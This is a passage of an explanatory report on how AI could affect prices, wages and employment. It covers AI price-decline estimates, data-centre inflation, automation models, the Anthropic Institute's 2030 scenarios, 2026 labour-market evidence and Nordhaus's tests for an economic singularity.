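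The test also has a weakness, because Nordhaus assumed that rising incomes don't systematically push people towards goods that are getting more expensive. Richer people do spend more on health care, whose relative price has been rising. Part of the shift in spending may therefore reflect rising incomes, in which case cheap and expensive goods are better substitutes than his result implies. The test is still the most direct evidence on whether cheap AI services would come to dominate household budgets, and most of the goods that became cheaper did not.

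### A basket over three years

The same mechanism limits how long a collapse in one group of prices can pull down the price level. Suppose households spend 20% of their money on digital services and 80% on everything else. In one year, digital services become 90% cheaper and everything else becomes 3% dearer. A basket that cost $100 now costs

$20 × 0.1 + $80 × 1.03 = $84.40

so the index falls by about 16%. The following year brings exactly the same price changes, and the basket costs $0.20 + $84.87 = $85.07. The index rises by about 1%. If people buy the same quantities as before, the digital part has shrunk to about 2% of their spending, and a 90% fall in 2% of the basket no longer offsets a 3% rise in the rest. In the third year, inflation is 2.8%.

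This basket assumes an elasticity of zero, but people would probably buy more digital services as they got cheaper.

| Elasticity | Price level, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −16% | +1% | +3% |
| 0.5 | −23% | −7% | 0% |
| 1 | −35% | −35% | −35% |

At an elasticity of one, digital services keep their 20% share of spending, so each further fall in their price of the same percentage lowers the overall price level by as much as the last. Nordhaus's result suggests an elasticity below one for most goods. In that case the share shrinks as prices fall, and even a very large fall would affect the overall price level mostly in the first year or two.

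The central bank would struggle to offset such a fall. To reach 2% inflation in the first year, it would have to let other prices rise by 25%, which no central bank would be likely to try. If the same 90% fall took ten years, other prices would have to rise by nearly 8% in the first year and by less in each later year. The price level is therefore most likely to drop if AI suddenly makes a large part of the basket cheap.

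The 20% is generous. Bloch estimates that an average American household spends $8,000 to $12,000 a year on services that mainly help people cope with complexity, such as tax preparation and insurance broking, and thinks AI agents could save it $4,000 to $7,000. His scenario also has a standard of living that cost $100,000 in 2025 costing $85,000 in 2027. The savings he itemises would account for less than half of that $15,000 drop.

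### Yarn, light and computing

Cotton yarn is a real example of the shrinking digital part. The figures below come from Thomas Ellison's 1886 history of the cotton trade and are in shillings (s) and pence (d), with 12 pence to the shilling.

| Year | Price of a pound of medium yarn | Raw cotton in it | Spinning and profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1779 | 16s | 2s | 14s |
| 1799 | 7s 6d | 3s 4d | 4s 2d |
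| 1812 | 2s 6d | 1s 6d | 1s |
| 1830 | 1s 2½d | 7¾d | 6¾d |

Between 1779 and 1812 the cost of spinning fell by 93% and the price of yarn by 84%. Prices in Britain as a whole roughly doubled over the same period, largely because of war. Raw cotton rose from an eighth of the price of yarn to three-fifths, so by 1812 better spinning machines alone could not make yarn much cheaper. Much of the later fall in price came from cheaper cotton, which enslaved people grew on American plantations.

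The price of light fell more gradually, but by much more. In a 1996 study, Nordhaus estimated what people paid for 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly the light an ordinary bulb gives in an hour. In 1800, an American using tallow candles had to work more than five hours to buy that much light. In 1992 it took less than half a second. The money price fell from about 40 cents to about a tenth of a cent. Yet conventional price indices implied that lighting had become three to five times more expensive, because they tracked the prices of candles, lamp oil and electricity but missed most of the savings when people switched from one to the next.

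The price of computing fell much faster than the price of light, yet American consumer prices rose about 17-fold between 1940 and 2014. Computing, like light, was too small a part of spending to pull down the average, and nobody managed monetary policy to let the average fall.

### When the price level did fall

Between 1873 and 1896, the general level of wholesale prices fell by about half in the United States and by more than 40% in Britain. Railways, steamships and cheap steel had lowered the cost of many goods. Several countries had also tied their currencies to gold, and the supply of gold grew more slowly than the output people needed money to buy. After 1896, new mines in South Africa and a better way of extracting gold from ore increased the supply, and prices rose until the First World War. Technology kept improving throughout, so it can't by itself explain why prices stopped falling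 and started to rise.

Economists still argue about whether the falling prices did harm. People in Britain at the time spoke of a "Great Depression", and the United States had severe slumps after 1873 and 1893. But American output more than doubled over the whole period. In a 2004 study of 17 countries over more than a century, Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe found a link between falling prices and depression in the 1930s but almost none at other times.

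The averages don't show who lost. A farmer who borrowed $1,000 when wheat sold for $1 a bushel owed the value of 1,000 bushels. When wheat fell to 50 cents, he owed the value of 2,000, plus interest. He could still have paid if better machines had doubled his harvest, but many farmers' harvests had not doubled. Their anger about this dominated the American presidential election of 1896. The same would apply if AI lowered prices. A household would benefit only if its own income held up, and its debts would not shrink as prices fell.

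### How fast AI itself is getting cheaper

The estimates of AI's price differ enormously because they measure different things.

| Study | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score | since 2023 | 92% |
| Du | Price per token of economy models | 2020–26 | 47% |
| Zhu | Price per token across models on sale, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% |
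| Bontadini and colleagues | Price per token of new leading models, adjusted for capability | March 2023 to March 2026 | 38.5% |
| Bontadini and colleagues | The same without the adjustment | March 2023 to March 2026 | 24.5% |
| Zhu | Price per token of each model, from month to month | January 2025 to July 2026 | 7% |

(A token is a chunk of text, on average about three-quarters of a word, and AI companies charge by the token.)

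The fastest estimate comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI. Roodman tracked the lowest cost of reaching each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, a $50,000 car would cost $296 two years later, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). They calculate that the cost fell four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries.

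AI prices have fallen at different rates for different tasks, and the fall has slowed. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. According to DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor* ("AI is getting cheaper faster than almost any technology in history"), a Turkish summary of Roodman's report, the quarterly fall started at 66% and had slowed to 32% two years later. Over a full year, the first rate would cut prices 75-fold and the second fivefold.

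Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that companies hardly cut the price of a model once it is on sale. His price index falls because new models, which arrive in bursts, do more for about the same money. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. His method is closer to what a statistics office would need, because it covers the whole market, whereas Roodman follows only the cheapest model that is good enough.

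Zhu's estimate of how fast prices fell depends on how much better the new models really are. Six of the benchmarks behind his capability scale show signs that models had seen the questions in training. Without those six, the estimated annual price fall shrinks from 40% to 29%, and he can no longer rule out that prices did not fall. He also could not establish that the cost of a completed task fell, but this doesn't contradict Roodman, because Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses.

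The adjustment by Bontadini and colleagues is weaker because it relies on a scale whose zero point is arbitrary. They divide a model's price by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so GPT-5, with 150 points, counts as 15% more AI per token than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 130. If every model scored 100 points less, GPT-5 would count as 67% more.

Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that token prices have fallen roughly 600-fold since 2020 and that the price of economy models halves every 1.1 years.

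Which estimate matters depends on the buyer. A firm that uses AI to sort its post needs the same quality every year, so its costs can fall as fast as Roodman estimates. A firm that always buys the best model pays close to the unadjusted price of new models, and may also use more tokens. Official statistics could miss much of the fall either way. The American Bureau of Labor Statistics follows the prices of the same software products over time. That method produced the 7% figure from Zhu's data, and it is much like the one that once overstated the price of light.

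### What the building boom does to prices

In 2026 AI was raising some prices. Data centres need many memory chips, and manufacturers had moved production towards the expensive kinds that AI uses. By the end of 2025 demand for memory exceeded supply by 10%, and the most common type cost 50% more than in the previous quarter, according to KIOS's *Memory loss* (2025). The next new factory was not due to open until 2027.

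Associated Press' *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (2026) reports a JPMorgan Chase estimate that the price of some memory chips would rise by as much as 400% between 2024 and the end of 2026. In June Apple raised the prices of its laptops and iPads by about 15% to 25%, and Microsoft announced a $100 rise for its Xbox console. Electricity prices were also rising as data centres took more of the new supply. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft drove these increases by investing about $720 billion in a single year.

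Many economists expected all this to add about half a percentage point to core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, by the end of 2026. The effect is modest, and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, usually ignores one-off price rises. But inflation had already been above the Fed's 2% target for more than five years, partly because of tariffs and the war with Iran.

A Federal Reserve speech from July sorts economic shocks by whether they first affect demand or supply. AI raises demand before supply, because companies buy chips, concrete and electricity before the data centres produce anything. Philip Jefferson, the Fed's vice chair, expects the supply of chips to catch up and AI to raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually", according to Stocktwits' *Fed Vice Chair Says AI’s Trillion-Dollar Infrastructure Push Is Adding To Inflation*. Until then, he said,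 inflation is the more important signal for interest rates. Prices in September were 3.6% higher than a year before, or 3.1% on the core measure. American Banker reports that Jefferson called the timing and size of AI's productivity gains uncertain, while the demand was already there.

Other officials sounded more worried. CBS News' *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says* (2026) reports that Austan Goolsbee blames data centres and other AI investment for part of the inflation. In mid-November the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, was about to hold a forum on what AI means for monetary policy, according to Marketplace's *The AI boom has handed the Fed an inflation problem* (2026). The Fed had left interest rates unchanged in October, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers*, expected it to raise them soon.

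Higher interest rates may be a poor remedy. A company that expects AI to transform its business will probably borrow at 6% almost as readily as at 5%, whereas a family buying a house may not. The Fed could slow house building and car sales while the chip shortage continues. Higher rates would still hold down the price level, but the harm would fall on people who have little to do with AI.

### Would mass layoffs cause a slump?

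Prices can also fall because customers have no money. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published in February 2026, is a memo written as if from June 2028, and its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". As Lichtenberg summarises it, AI agents replace programmers, financial advisers and middle managers, and their employers spend the savings on more AI, which replaces more people. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, the stock market has fallen by 38%, and well-paid borrowers default on part of the $13 trillion that Americans owe on their mortgages. Output keeps growing, but the income goes to the owners of computing power and never reaches ordinary consumers, so Citrini calls this output "Ghost GDP". Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay was partly to blame for that week's fall in share prices.

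The core argument is Steven Hill's from 2015, with AI as the main cause. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities replied that the slump Citrini describes would happen only if labour income collapsed and owners spent none of their gains.

A slump would need less than that. Suppose $10 of every $100 of national income moves from workers, who spend 95 cents of each dollar, to owners, who still spend or invest 50 cents. Total spending falls by $4.50, or 4.5%, before any knock-on effects. American output fell by about as much in the recession of 2007–09. A shift this large is unlikely to happen quickly, since labour's share of American income has fallen only a few percentage points in the 25 years since 2000. Central banks and governments would have plenty of time to respond to a ten-point loss over 20 years, but they might not if it happened in two.

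Citrini's firms also spend their savings on computing, which pays builders, electricians and chipmakers. In 2026 this kind of spending was strong enough to push prices up. It offers less protection against a slump later, because if companies finish building their data centres, or decide they have built too many, the investment stops but the workers' lost income doesn't come back.

Flight adds that replacing office workers on a large scale would require far more computing power, which would raise the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. Zhu's index stopped falling in the same months that memory prices soared, which fits this argument but doesn't prove it. New chip factories could ease the shortage within a few years, though, so it could delay a wave of layoffs without preventing it. Flight also cites an 11% rise in job advertisements for software engineers over a year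 and stable daily use of AI at work. This is a fair reply to the claim that the collapse had begun by early 2026, but it is weak evidence about 2028.

Bloch accepts that office workers would lose jobs but replies that prices matter as much as pay. Suppose a household earns $100,000, pays $25,000 on its mortgage and spends $65,000 on everything else. If its income falls by 10% and its other costs by 20%, it has $13,000 left over instead of $10,000. This works as an average, but a slump would not cut every household's income by 10%. If one earner loses a job and the household's income falls to $50,000, it can't pay its bills, which are still $77,000 after prices fall. Mortgage defaults come from households like that one, and Bloch avoids this problem mainly by assuming that most people who lose their jobs soon start businesses.

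Bloch also distinguishes price falls caused by cheaper production from those caused by weak demand. In his scenario, wages stagnate but shops sell more goods because everything costs less. In Citrini's, sales should fall along with prices. So if American prices start to fall, the quantity of goods and services people buy will help to show which scenario is closer to what is happening.

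## Working out what happens to jobs and wages

Cheaper goods help a household only if it still has an income, and for most households that means pay from a job. Average pay follows an identity, an equation that is true by definition:

average wage = labour share × output per worker

If a country produces $100,000 per worker and workers receive 60% of income, the average worker earns $60,000. If automation then cuts the labour share to 45%, the average wage rises only if output per worker passes about $133,000. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, report that the American labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. By itself that would have cut average pay by 14%, but productivity growth of 2% a year makes up such a loss in less than eight years.

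The identity covers only people who have jobs. If a firm with 100 staff on $30 an hour keeps 40 of them and raises their pay to $40, its average wage rises by a third while its wage bill falls by almost half. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) shows that the same can happen across a whole economy as it nears full automation. Labour income shrinks because jobs disappear, while pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises.

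### Can a falling labour share raise pay?

Autor and Kausik prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on how much capital there is per hour of work. In the simplest case, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one. If k is capital per hour and λ is the labour share, output per hour is then k^(1 − λ) and the wage is λ × k^(1 − λ). With k at 10, a labour share of 60% gives a wage of 1.51, a share of 43% gives 1.60 and a share of 20% gives 1.26. When people do nearly all the work, capital adds little to output, so using it for more of the work raises wages. Once the labour share falls below the level that gives the highest wage, workers lose more from their smaller share than they gain from higher output.

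Autor and Kausik use data on 12 rich countries and conclude that the labour share in all of them is above the level that would maximise wages, so more automation should raise average pay. They also estimate that the falling labour share produced about 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

These estimates depend on the unit used to measure capital. American capital per hour worked is in the hundreds when measured in dollars but a fraction of one when measured in thousands of dollars, and with the smaller number the formula above implies that a lower labour share always reduces the wage. A country's pay can't depend on the unit economists choose, so the estimates are weak evidence that today's labour share is too high. In theory, a falling share can still raise pay. Autor and Kausik add that this doesn't hold when the share falls because firms have gained market power,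 since workers then lose income without a gain in output.

### The race between automation and capital

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine what happens to wages as machines approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean the ability to do everything people can. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine would need to do them, and machines take over those that need the least first.

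A small example with the same structure shows the main result. An economy has 100 workers and 300 machines. On any task machines can do, one machine does as much as one worker, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 25% | 171 | 1.65 | 96% |
| 50% | 300 | 2.25 | 75% |
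| 65% | 380 | 1.77 | 47% |
| 75% or more | 400 | 1.00 | 25% |

At first automation raises pay, because workers concentrate on the tasks that only they can do while machines do the rest. Once about half of tasks are automated, pay starts to fall because too many workers crowd into the remaining tasks. At 75%, there are as many workers for each human task as machines for each automated one. Beyond that, some workers have to do jobs that machines can also do, so nobody earns more than a machine does, even though a quarter of the tasks may still need people.

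More machines can reverse the fall in wages. If the economy had 900 machines instead of 300 when they could do 75% of tasks, the wage would be 4, because people would be scarce again. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Once machines can do every task, though, the wage is 1 however many machines there are.

Korinek and Suh find that wages can rise forever if human tasks have no upper limit of difficulty and enough of them are very hard. If there is an upper limit, wages collapse when machines reach it, however much people save. They think a limit is plausible because the brain has finite computing power. In their simulations of full automation within 20 years and within five, growth is up to ten times faster than usual, and wages collapse before the last task is automated. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large block of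 work but leaves a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse, then recover once capital has caught up. Society could also choose to reserve some jobs for humans, such as judge and priest. They find that enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even after full automation became possible.

How far wages would fall is much less certain than whether they could fall. Trammell and Korinek (2023) point out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that several versions of such a model fit past data equally well but imply different wages after full automation.

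Their review also covers cases in which pay does not collapse. If machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people, pay rises with output, as in Nordhaus's simulation. Even robots identical to people need not lower pay permanently. Trammell and Korinek compare their arrival to immigration by people with the same skills as the existing population, where wages return to their earlier level once investors have built enough equipment for everyone.

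Robots harm workers more when they compete with them for that equipment. Suppose investors can put money into robots that work alone or into equipment that people use. As robots improve, investors move money out of workers' equipment until both investments earn the same return, which leaves workers with less equipment. If equipment earns a third of the income in production that uses workers, and robots become 10% more efficient each year, the technology that workers use has to improve by more than 5% a year for pay to rise.

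Scarce land and minerals can have a similar effect, because they become more expensive as the number of machines grows. But when natural resources earn 5% of income, roughly the upper end of today's range, and all progress goes into better machines, Trammell and Korinek's formula implies that wages fall only if the elasticity of substitution between machines and people exceeds 20. At that level, machines are almost perfect substitutes for people.

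### Wages that no longer follow GDP

*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, models the very long run. It assumes that AI can do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. In this model, a worker is worth the computing power that employers save by hiring a person. That amount is above zero because computers have other uses, but it stops growing even as the economy continues to grow.

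If machines in the example above can do every task and their number rises from 300 to 9,900, output rises from 400 to 10,000. The 100 workers still earn 1 each, so their share of income falls from 25% to 1%.

Restrepo expects people to keep some work that the economy can grow without, perhaps in hospitality, live performance or crafts. Pay for this work would not keep rising, because employers would use computers instead if it became expensive enough.

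Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much in this world as they did before AGI. If they didn't, some could move to a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. But his starting point is an economy with no computing power, the first row of the table, where the wage is also 1. Workers today already earn more than that because machines help them. A worker in the table who earned 2.25 would lose more than half of that, which is consistent with the proof. Restrepo notes that the argument fails if the AI economy competes with the zone for land or energy.

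### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

These models describe where wages could end up, but they barely cover unemployment or the next few years. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published a model of both in September 2026. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) follows the American economy month by month until the start of 2030, without assigning probabilities to its scenarios.

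Korinek and colleagues divide all work into tasks and count each time a task is done separately, which allows for firms that use AI to review some contracts and not others. AI can either make a worker faster or take over the task entirely. The pace of change depends on how many tasks AI can affect, how often people use it for them, and how much it saves. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and firms used it for a tenth of those, so about 1.4% of work involved AI.

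| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of that work AI does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The extreme scenario requires AI's share of work to grow about 21-fold in three and a half years, doubling roughly every nine and a half months.

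Cognitive occupations, which include management, the professions, sales and office work, employ 62% of workers, and AI affects only this group. The second group is everyone else, from electricians to care assistants. With an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, cheaper office work makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. For example, cheaper building designs and permits could lead to more construction and raise demand for builders.

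Cognitive workers therefore need to move to the other group, but two frictions slow them down. One is the difficulty of changing occupation. In normal times, only one in seven unemployed people who find work changes group. Korinek and colleagues represent this by counting an hour of searching outside one's own group as 0.17 hours of effective searching, which they lower to 0.08 in the substantial scenario and 0.04 in the extreme one.

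The other friction is that employers are slow to cut pay. When demand for cognitive work falls, the wage closes only half of the gap to its new market level each year. Until it gets there, firms want fewer workers at the going wage than are available, and they lay off the rest.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
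| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Total labour income barely changes in the extreme scenario. If GDP without AI is 100, workers receive 60 and owners of capital receive 40. With AI, GDP is 132.4 and workers receive 45.2% of it, or 59.8. Owners of capital receive the whole gain, and their income rises 81%, from 40 to 72.6.

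Total labour income is almost unchanged even though the average wage is 9.7% higher, because about 8% fewer people have jobs (1.097 × 0.916 = 1.005). Within that total, the wage bill of cognitive occupations falls by 31%, and that of the other group rises by nearly as much in dollars. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together, would restore what cognitive workers lost and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. They know of no precedent for transfers on that scale in response to new technology.

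One uncertain input that matters a great deal is how quickly investors can supply more capital. Wages depend on whether capital grows fast enough to offset the downward pressure from automation, and in the extreme scenario this plays out in less than four years. If investors respond a third as strongly as Korinek and colleagues assume, the average wage in that scenario ends 9% below its no-AI path instead of 10% above. If capital is available without limit at the usual return, the average wage ends 30% above that path.

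The second is how fast employers cut pay. If wages adjusted at once, cognitive unemployment in 2030 would be only 2.6%, but cognitive pay would be 42% lower than without AI. If only a tenth of the gap closed each year, pay would hold up, but 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. An observer who tracked only pay or only unemployment could therefore badly misjudge the damage. A count of handloom weavers in the 1820s, for example, would have missed the fall in their pay.

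### What the model leaves out

AI affects only cognitive work in the model, and Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they do not model rapid progress in robotics. Leaving out robotics keeps labour income higher in the model, where office workers' losses are offset only because builders, nursing assistants and drivers earn a third more. If robots merely cancelled those workers' gains, total labour income would be about a fifth lower than without AI, before counting any other effects. In *Transformative AI*, slides for a talk at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) lists self-replicating robots that devalue physical labour among the developments he expects "soon" after AI has devalued cognitive work.

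Korinek and colleagues also leave out recessions, financial crises and the kind of slump in demand that Citrini described, so their unemployment figures could be too low. On the other hand, they ignore the boost to demand from building data centres.

A singularity cannot happen in the model either. AI speeds up research only a little, because research still needs physical work, and better research doesn't automate further tasks. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research speedup a probable lower bound. Any acceleration in AI itself has to be assumed. The extreme scenario's 15% growth follows from assuming very capable AI, so it isn't evidence that such AI will arrive.

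The model also leaves out individual workers. In the model, an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. But people who lose a job and find another typically take a pay cut of 10% to 20%, and the losses are concentrated among those who change occupation.

These findings call for some care because Anthropic, which published them, sells the kind of product the model describes. Korinek and colleagues also estimated how much work AI affects partly from how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI system. The company could gain both from making AI look powerful and from making its effects look manageable, so the direction of any bias isn't obvious. But Korinek and colleagues printed every equation and input, and anyone can change the main ones online. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public guide to the scenarios, also lists unresolved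 objections from outside economists. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. Others thought the extreme scenario was closer to a thought experiment, or that the modest one understated what was already visible.

### The same job losses over five years and over thirty

If AI eliminates half the jobs in an occupation of 1,000 people, whether anyone has to be dismissed depends largely on how long this takes.

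If careers last 40 years, about 2.5% of workers retire each year. For normal times, Korinek and colleagues use rates at which 0.63% of cognitive workers become unemployed each month and 19% of those who find work again do so outside cognitive work. These moves add about 1.4% a year, so about 3.9% of cognitive workers leave the group each year even without AI.

| | Over 30 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|
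| Jobs lost per year | 17 | 100 |
| People who leave anyway in the first year | 39 | 39 |
| Dismissals over the whole period | none | about 345 |
| New people hired in the first year | 22 | none |

If the occupation halves over 30 years, retirements and ordinary moves always exceed the number of jobs lost, so employers never need to dismiss anyone. If it halves over five years, only about 155 people leave anyway, and employers make the remaining cuts through dismissals. With 3.9% of workers leaving each year, an occupation can halve in about 17 years without dismissals, or somewhat faster if one also counts people who move straight from one job to another.

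Dismissed workers also have trouble finding work, because their own occupation has stopped hiring. In normal times 22% of unemployed Americans find a job each month. If 19% of those jobs are outside the worker's old group, a dismissed worker has about a 4% chance of finding one each month, and the average wait is two years instead of four or five months. At these rates, about 130 of the original 1,000 would be unemployed at the end of the fifth year, or one in five of those still working or looking for work in the occupation. If changing occupation became about four times as hard, as in the extreme scenario, about 260 would be unemployed.

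Gradual automation also harms workers. Employers used to hire 39 people a year to replace those who left. In the first year of the 30-year decline they hire 22, and in the last year they hire three or four. Nobody loses a job, but a school leaver's chance of getting one drops by more than 40% in the first year. Slow automation therefore shows up first in the hiring of young people, much as it did when telephone operators' work was automated.

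Gradual automation also gives investors more time to build machines. In the earlier example, tripling the number of machines raised the wage from 1 to 4. Tripling the capital stock requires growth of 3.7% a year over 30 years, but 25% a year over five. The speed of automation can therefore determine whether it raises or lowers average pay.

Restrepo links the speed of change to whether computing power or know-how is scarce. If firms know how to automate a job but lack the computing power, they automate it gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least computing, and pay changes smoothly. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for a better algorithm, each discovery affects the labour market at once. Workers take a sudden pay cut when a discovery automates the last of their tasks that only people could do, while workers whose tasks can't yet be automated earn a temporary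 premium.

### What the 2026 data show

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, updated in August) uses ADP data to follow 3.5 to 5 million American employees each month, at firms with continuous records from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could do, and compares workers of the same age.

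Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. It grew by about 10% in the other three groups. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment rose by 4% in the most exposed group and by 6% overall, so there was no sign of widespread job losses.

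Firms adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more, and they did not cut base pay. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment held steady or grew in jobs where AI mostly helps workers.

This doesn't prove that AI was the cause, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap shrinks when they compare occupations with similar levels of education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Their sample also over-represents large firms and exposed occupations. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer jobs, or allow for remote work and interest rates, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. AI is therefore a likely contributor, but the size of its effect is unclear. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford,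 notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

An Irish government report described by Gizmodo also found that the adjustment had come mainly through hiring and entry. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reports an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers. It also mentions redundancies, mostly in finance and IT, but warns that some firms blame AI for cuts they are making for other reasons. It concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment.

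Other results show little or no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite three studies from 2025 that found no widespread fall in employment in jobs exposed to AI, and their own figures for workers of all ages combined agree. The ECB's *AI and the US Labour Market* describes the effect on total American employment as muted so far, but acknowledges that junior workers in exposed jobs are losing out.

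The Banque de France (2026), France's central bank, reported in May that euro area manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively expect to add more jobs, but found no clear pattern in construction and trade. These expectations are weaker evidence that AI creates jobs than they seem, because firms that are growing anyway may be the ones that can afford to invest in AI. French firms were less optimistic when the central bank asked them directly about AI's effect. In Genre and Parpais's survey of about 7,000 firms between February and April 2026, respondents expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

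### How each side can explain the data

A gradualist can point out that these findings resemble the first year of the 30-year decline, with firms replacing fewer of the people who leave, young applicants losing out, and total employment still growing. The gap has also been widening slightly more slowly. It reached 15% in the 32 months to July 2025, or just under half a percentage point a month, and grew by another four points in the following 11 months. AI improved enormously over that time, so if capability alone set the pace, the gap should have widened faster.

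Somebody who expects a sudden change can reply that beginners would be the first to go because their work is the easiest to specify and check, and that experienced workers are safe only until AI becomes reliable enough to work without them. The same pattern would appear in the last years before Chace's threshold and in a world where the threshold never comes. A rise in dismissals of experienced staff in exposed jobs would be much better evidence for the sudden view than the youth gap widening by another point.

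The null results so far are strong evidence against predictions that AI would have caused mass unemployment by now, but they hardly help in judging a forecast for 2029. Korinek and colleagues start all three of their scenarios from the same readings in mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. Even in the extreme scenario, cognitive unemployment was still 2.9% in mid-2026.

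## Reading the economic indicators

The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios for 2030 look almost the same in the mid-2026 data. To tell which one is unfolding, a reader needs to know which statistics would move first and how far they would have to move to rule out an ordinary good year.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus used his model to predict how the American economy would behave if a singularity were approaching. He then checked six predictions against data that ended around 2015.

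| Test | Reason for it | What he found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above one | Growth can run away only if machines replace labour easily | Close to one, on an unknown side | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rising | This is the model's main prediction | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital share rising | Machines do more of the work, so their owners get more of the income | Up about 0.2 points a year since 1990 and nearly 0.5 since 2000 | Weakly positive |
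| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Machines multiply faster than anything else | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Computers and software should end up as nearly all capital | Rising, mostly through software and other intellectual property | Weakly positive |
| Productivity growth rising outside information technology | If statisticians missed improvements in computers, the industries using them would seem to improve for no reason | No broad rise | Negative |

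Passing the productivity test would have proved little, because many things besides AI can raise productivity growth. The two tests that were passed are also weak evidence. Nordhaus had no good explanation for the rise in capital's share, and other economists suspect that much of it comes from housing or measurement errors. Information capital's share of all capital rose because of software, while the share of computers and similar equipment had recently fallen.

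He also estimated how long the two positive trends would take to reach a singularity, which he dates to the year growth passes 20%. In his simulation, that happens when capital's share of income passes 80%. Rising 0.47 percentage points a year, the share would reach that level in about 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to reach 80% of all capital.

A straight line is a poor way to date a break because it assumes that no break will happen. In the equation for self-improving AI, with r at 1.2 and growth starting at 20% a year, growth reaches 25% after five years, a gain of one point a year. Extending that line gives growth of 100% in year 80, but the equation gets there in year 20. A straight line can also predict a singularity that never comes, as it would if house prices caused the trend. The date also depends on where the line starts. At the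 slower pace that Nordhaus measured from 1990, capital's share would take about two centuries to rise by 40 points.

In the third quarter of 2026, labour received 53.0% of output in American business outside farming, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), leaving 47% for everything else. To reach 80% by 2040, the non-labour share would have to rise by about 2.4 points a year, five times as fast as Nordhaus's trend. A rise that fast would be easy to see within a few years.

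### The Transformation Tracker

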